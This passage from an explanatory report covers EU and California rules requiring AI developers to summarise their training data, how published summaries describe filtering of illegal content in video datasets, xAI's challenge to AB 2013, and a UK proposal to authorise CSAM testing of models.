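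Companies report the size of their video data much less precisely, choosing among three ranges: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and over 1 million hours. WebVid10M and InternVid fall in the same range, although InternVid is almost 15 times as long. The range describes the data after filtering, so readers can't work out how much a company removed.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

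On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, which an employee could use to report that a filter described in a summary was never used.

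Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. It wrote to developers that had not published the form on training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Other requests concerned security and the risks of the most advanced models. The article doesn't mention any questions about screening for violent, sexual or illegal content.

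#### What companies have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as one, but none from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Four of the five documents are for language models and the fifth is for Bria 3.2, an image generator, so none shows how a company describes its screening of video.

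The researchers scored the documents on up to 242 points. Apertus (a Swiss family of language models) and Bria got full marks for the section that includes the removal of illegal content. Full marks mean that the developers answered the form's questions clearly and completely, not that their filters work, because they weren't asked for evidence of that.

Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got the lowest marks. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft trained the model on public data includes the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which Blankvoort and colleagues call neither relevant nor clear. An equally general sentence about illegal content would not tell readers what a video filter missed.

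### California: a high-level summary

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay for it. Developers must post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets (California Legislature, 2024). According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the required details include sources, types of content and modifications, and the law exempts systems for security, aircraft operation and national defense.

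Removing unsafe videos from a dataset is a modification, so a developer could be expected to mention it. But in a high-level summary, the developer may state only that it filtered the data, without giving the threshold or the results.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as a short summary and expects many other developers to follow OpenAI and Anthropic's example. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies described their data in broad terms and left out details of particular datasets.

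The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court. According to the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, it argues among other things that the law is too vague because it doesn't define "high-level", "datasets" or "data point". The complaint about "data point" has some merit for video, because a data point could be a whole video or a single clip. xAI also objects that the law would expose trade secrets, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries that reveal little.

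### Permission to test for CSAM

Researchers are not legally allowed to inspect illegal images, and neither manual sampling nor a published summary solves that problem. In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorize AI developers and child-safety organizations to test whether models can generate CSAM. Without that authorization, a tester who generated such an image would risk committing a crime.

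The proposal covered models' outputs rather than their training data. Such a test could show that a video generator is dangerous, but not whether illegal files in the dataset were the cause, because a model can also produce harmful output by combining what it learned from lawful material.
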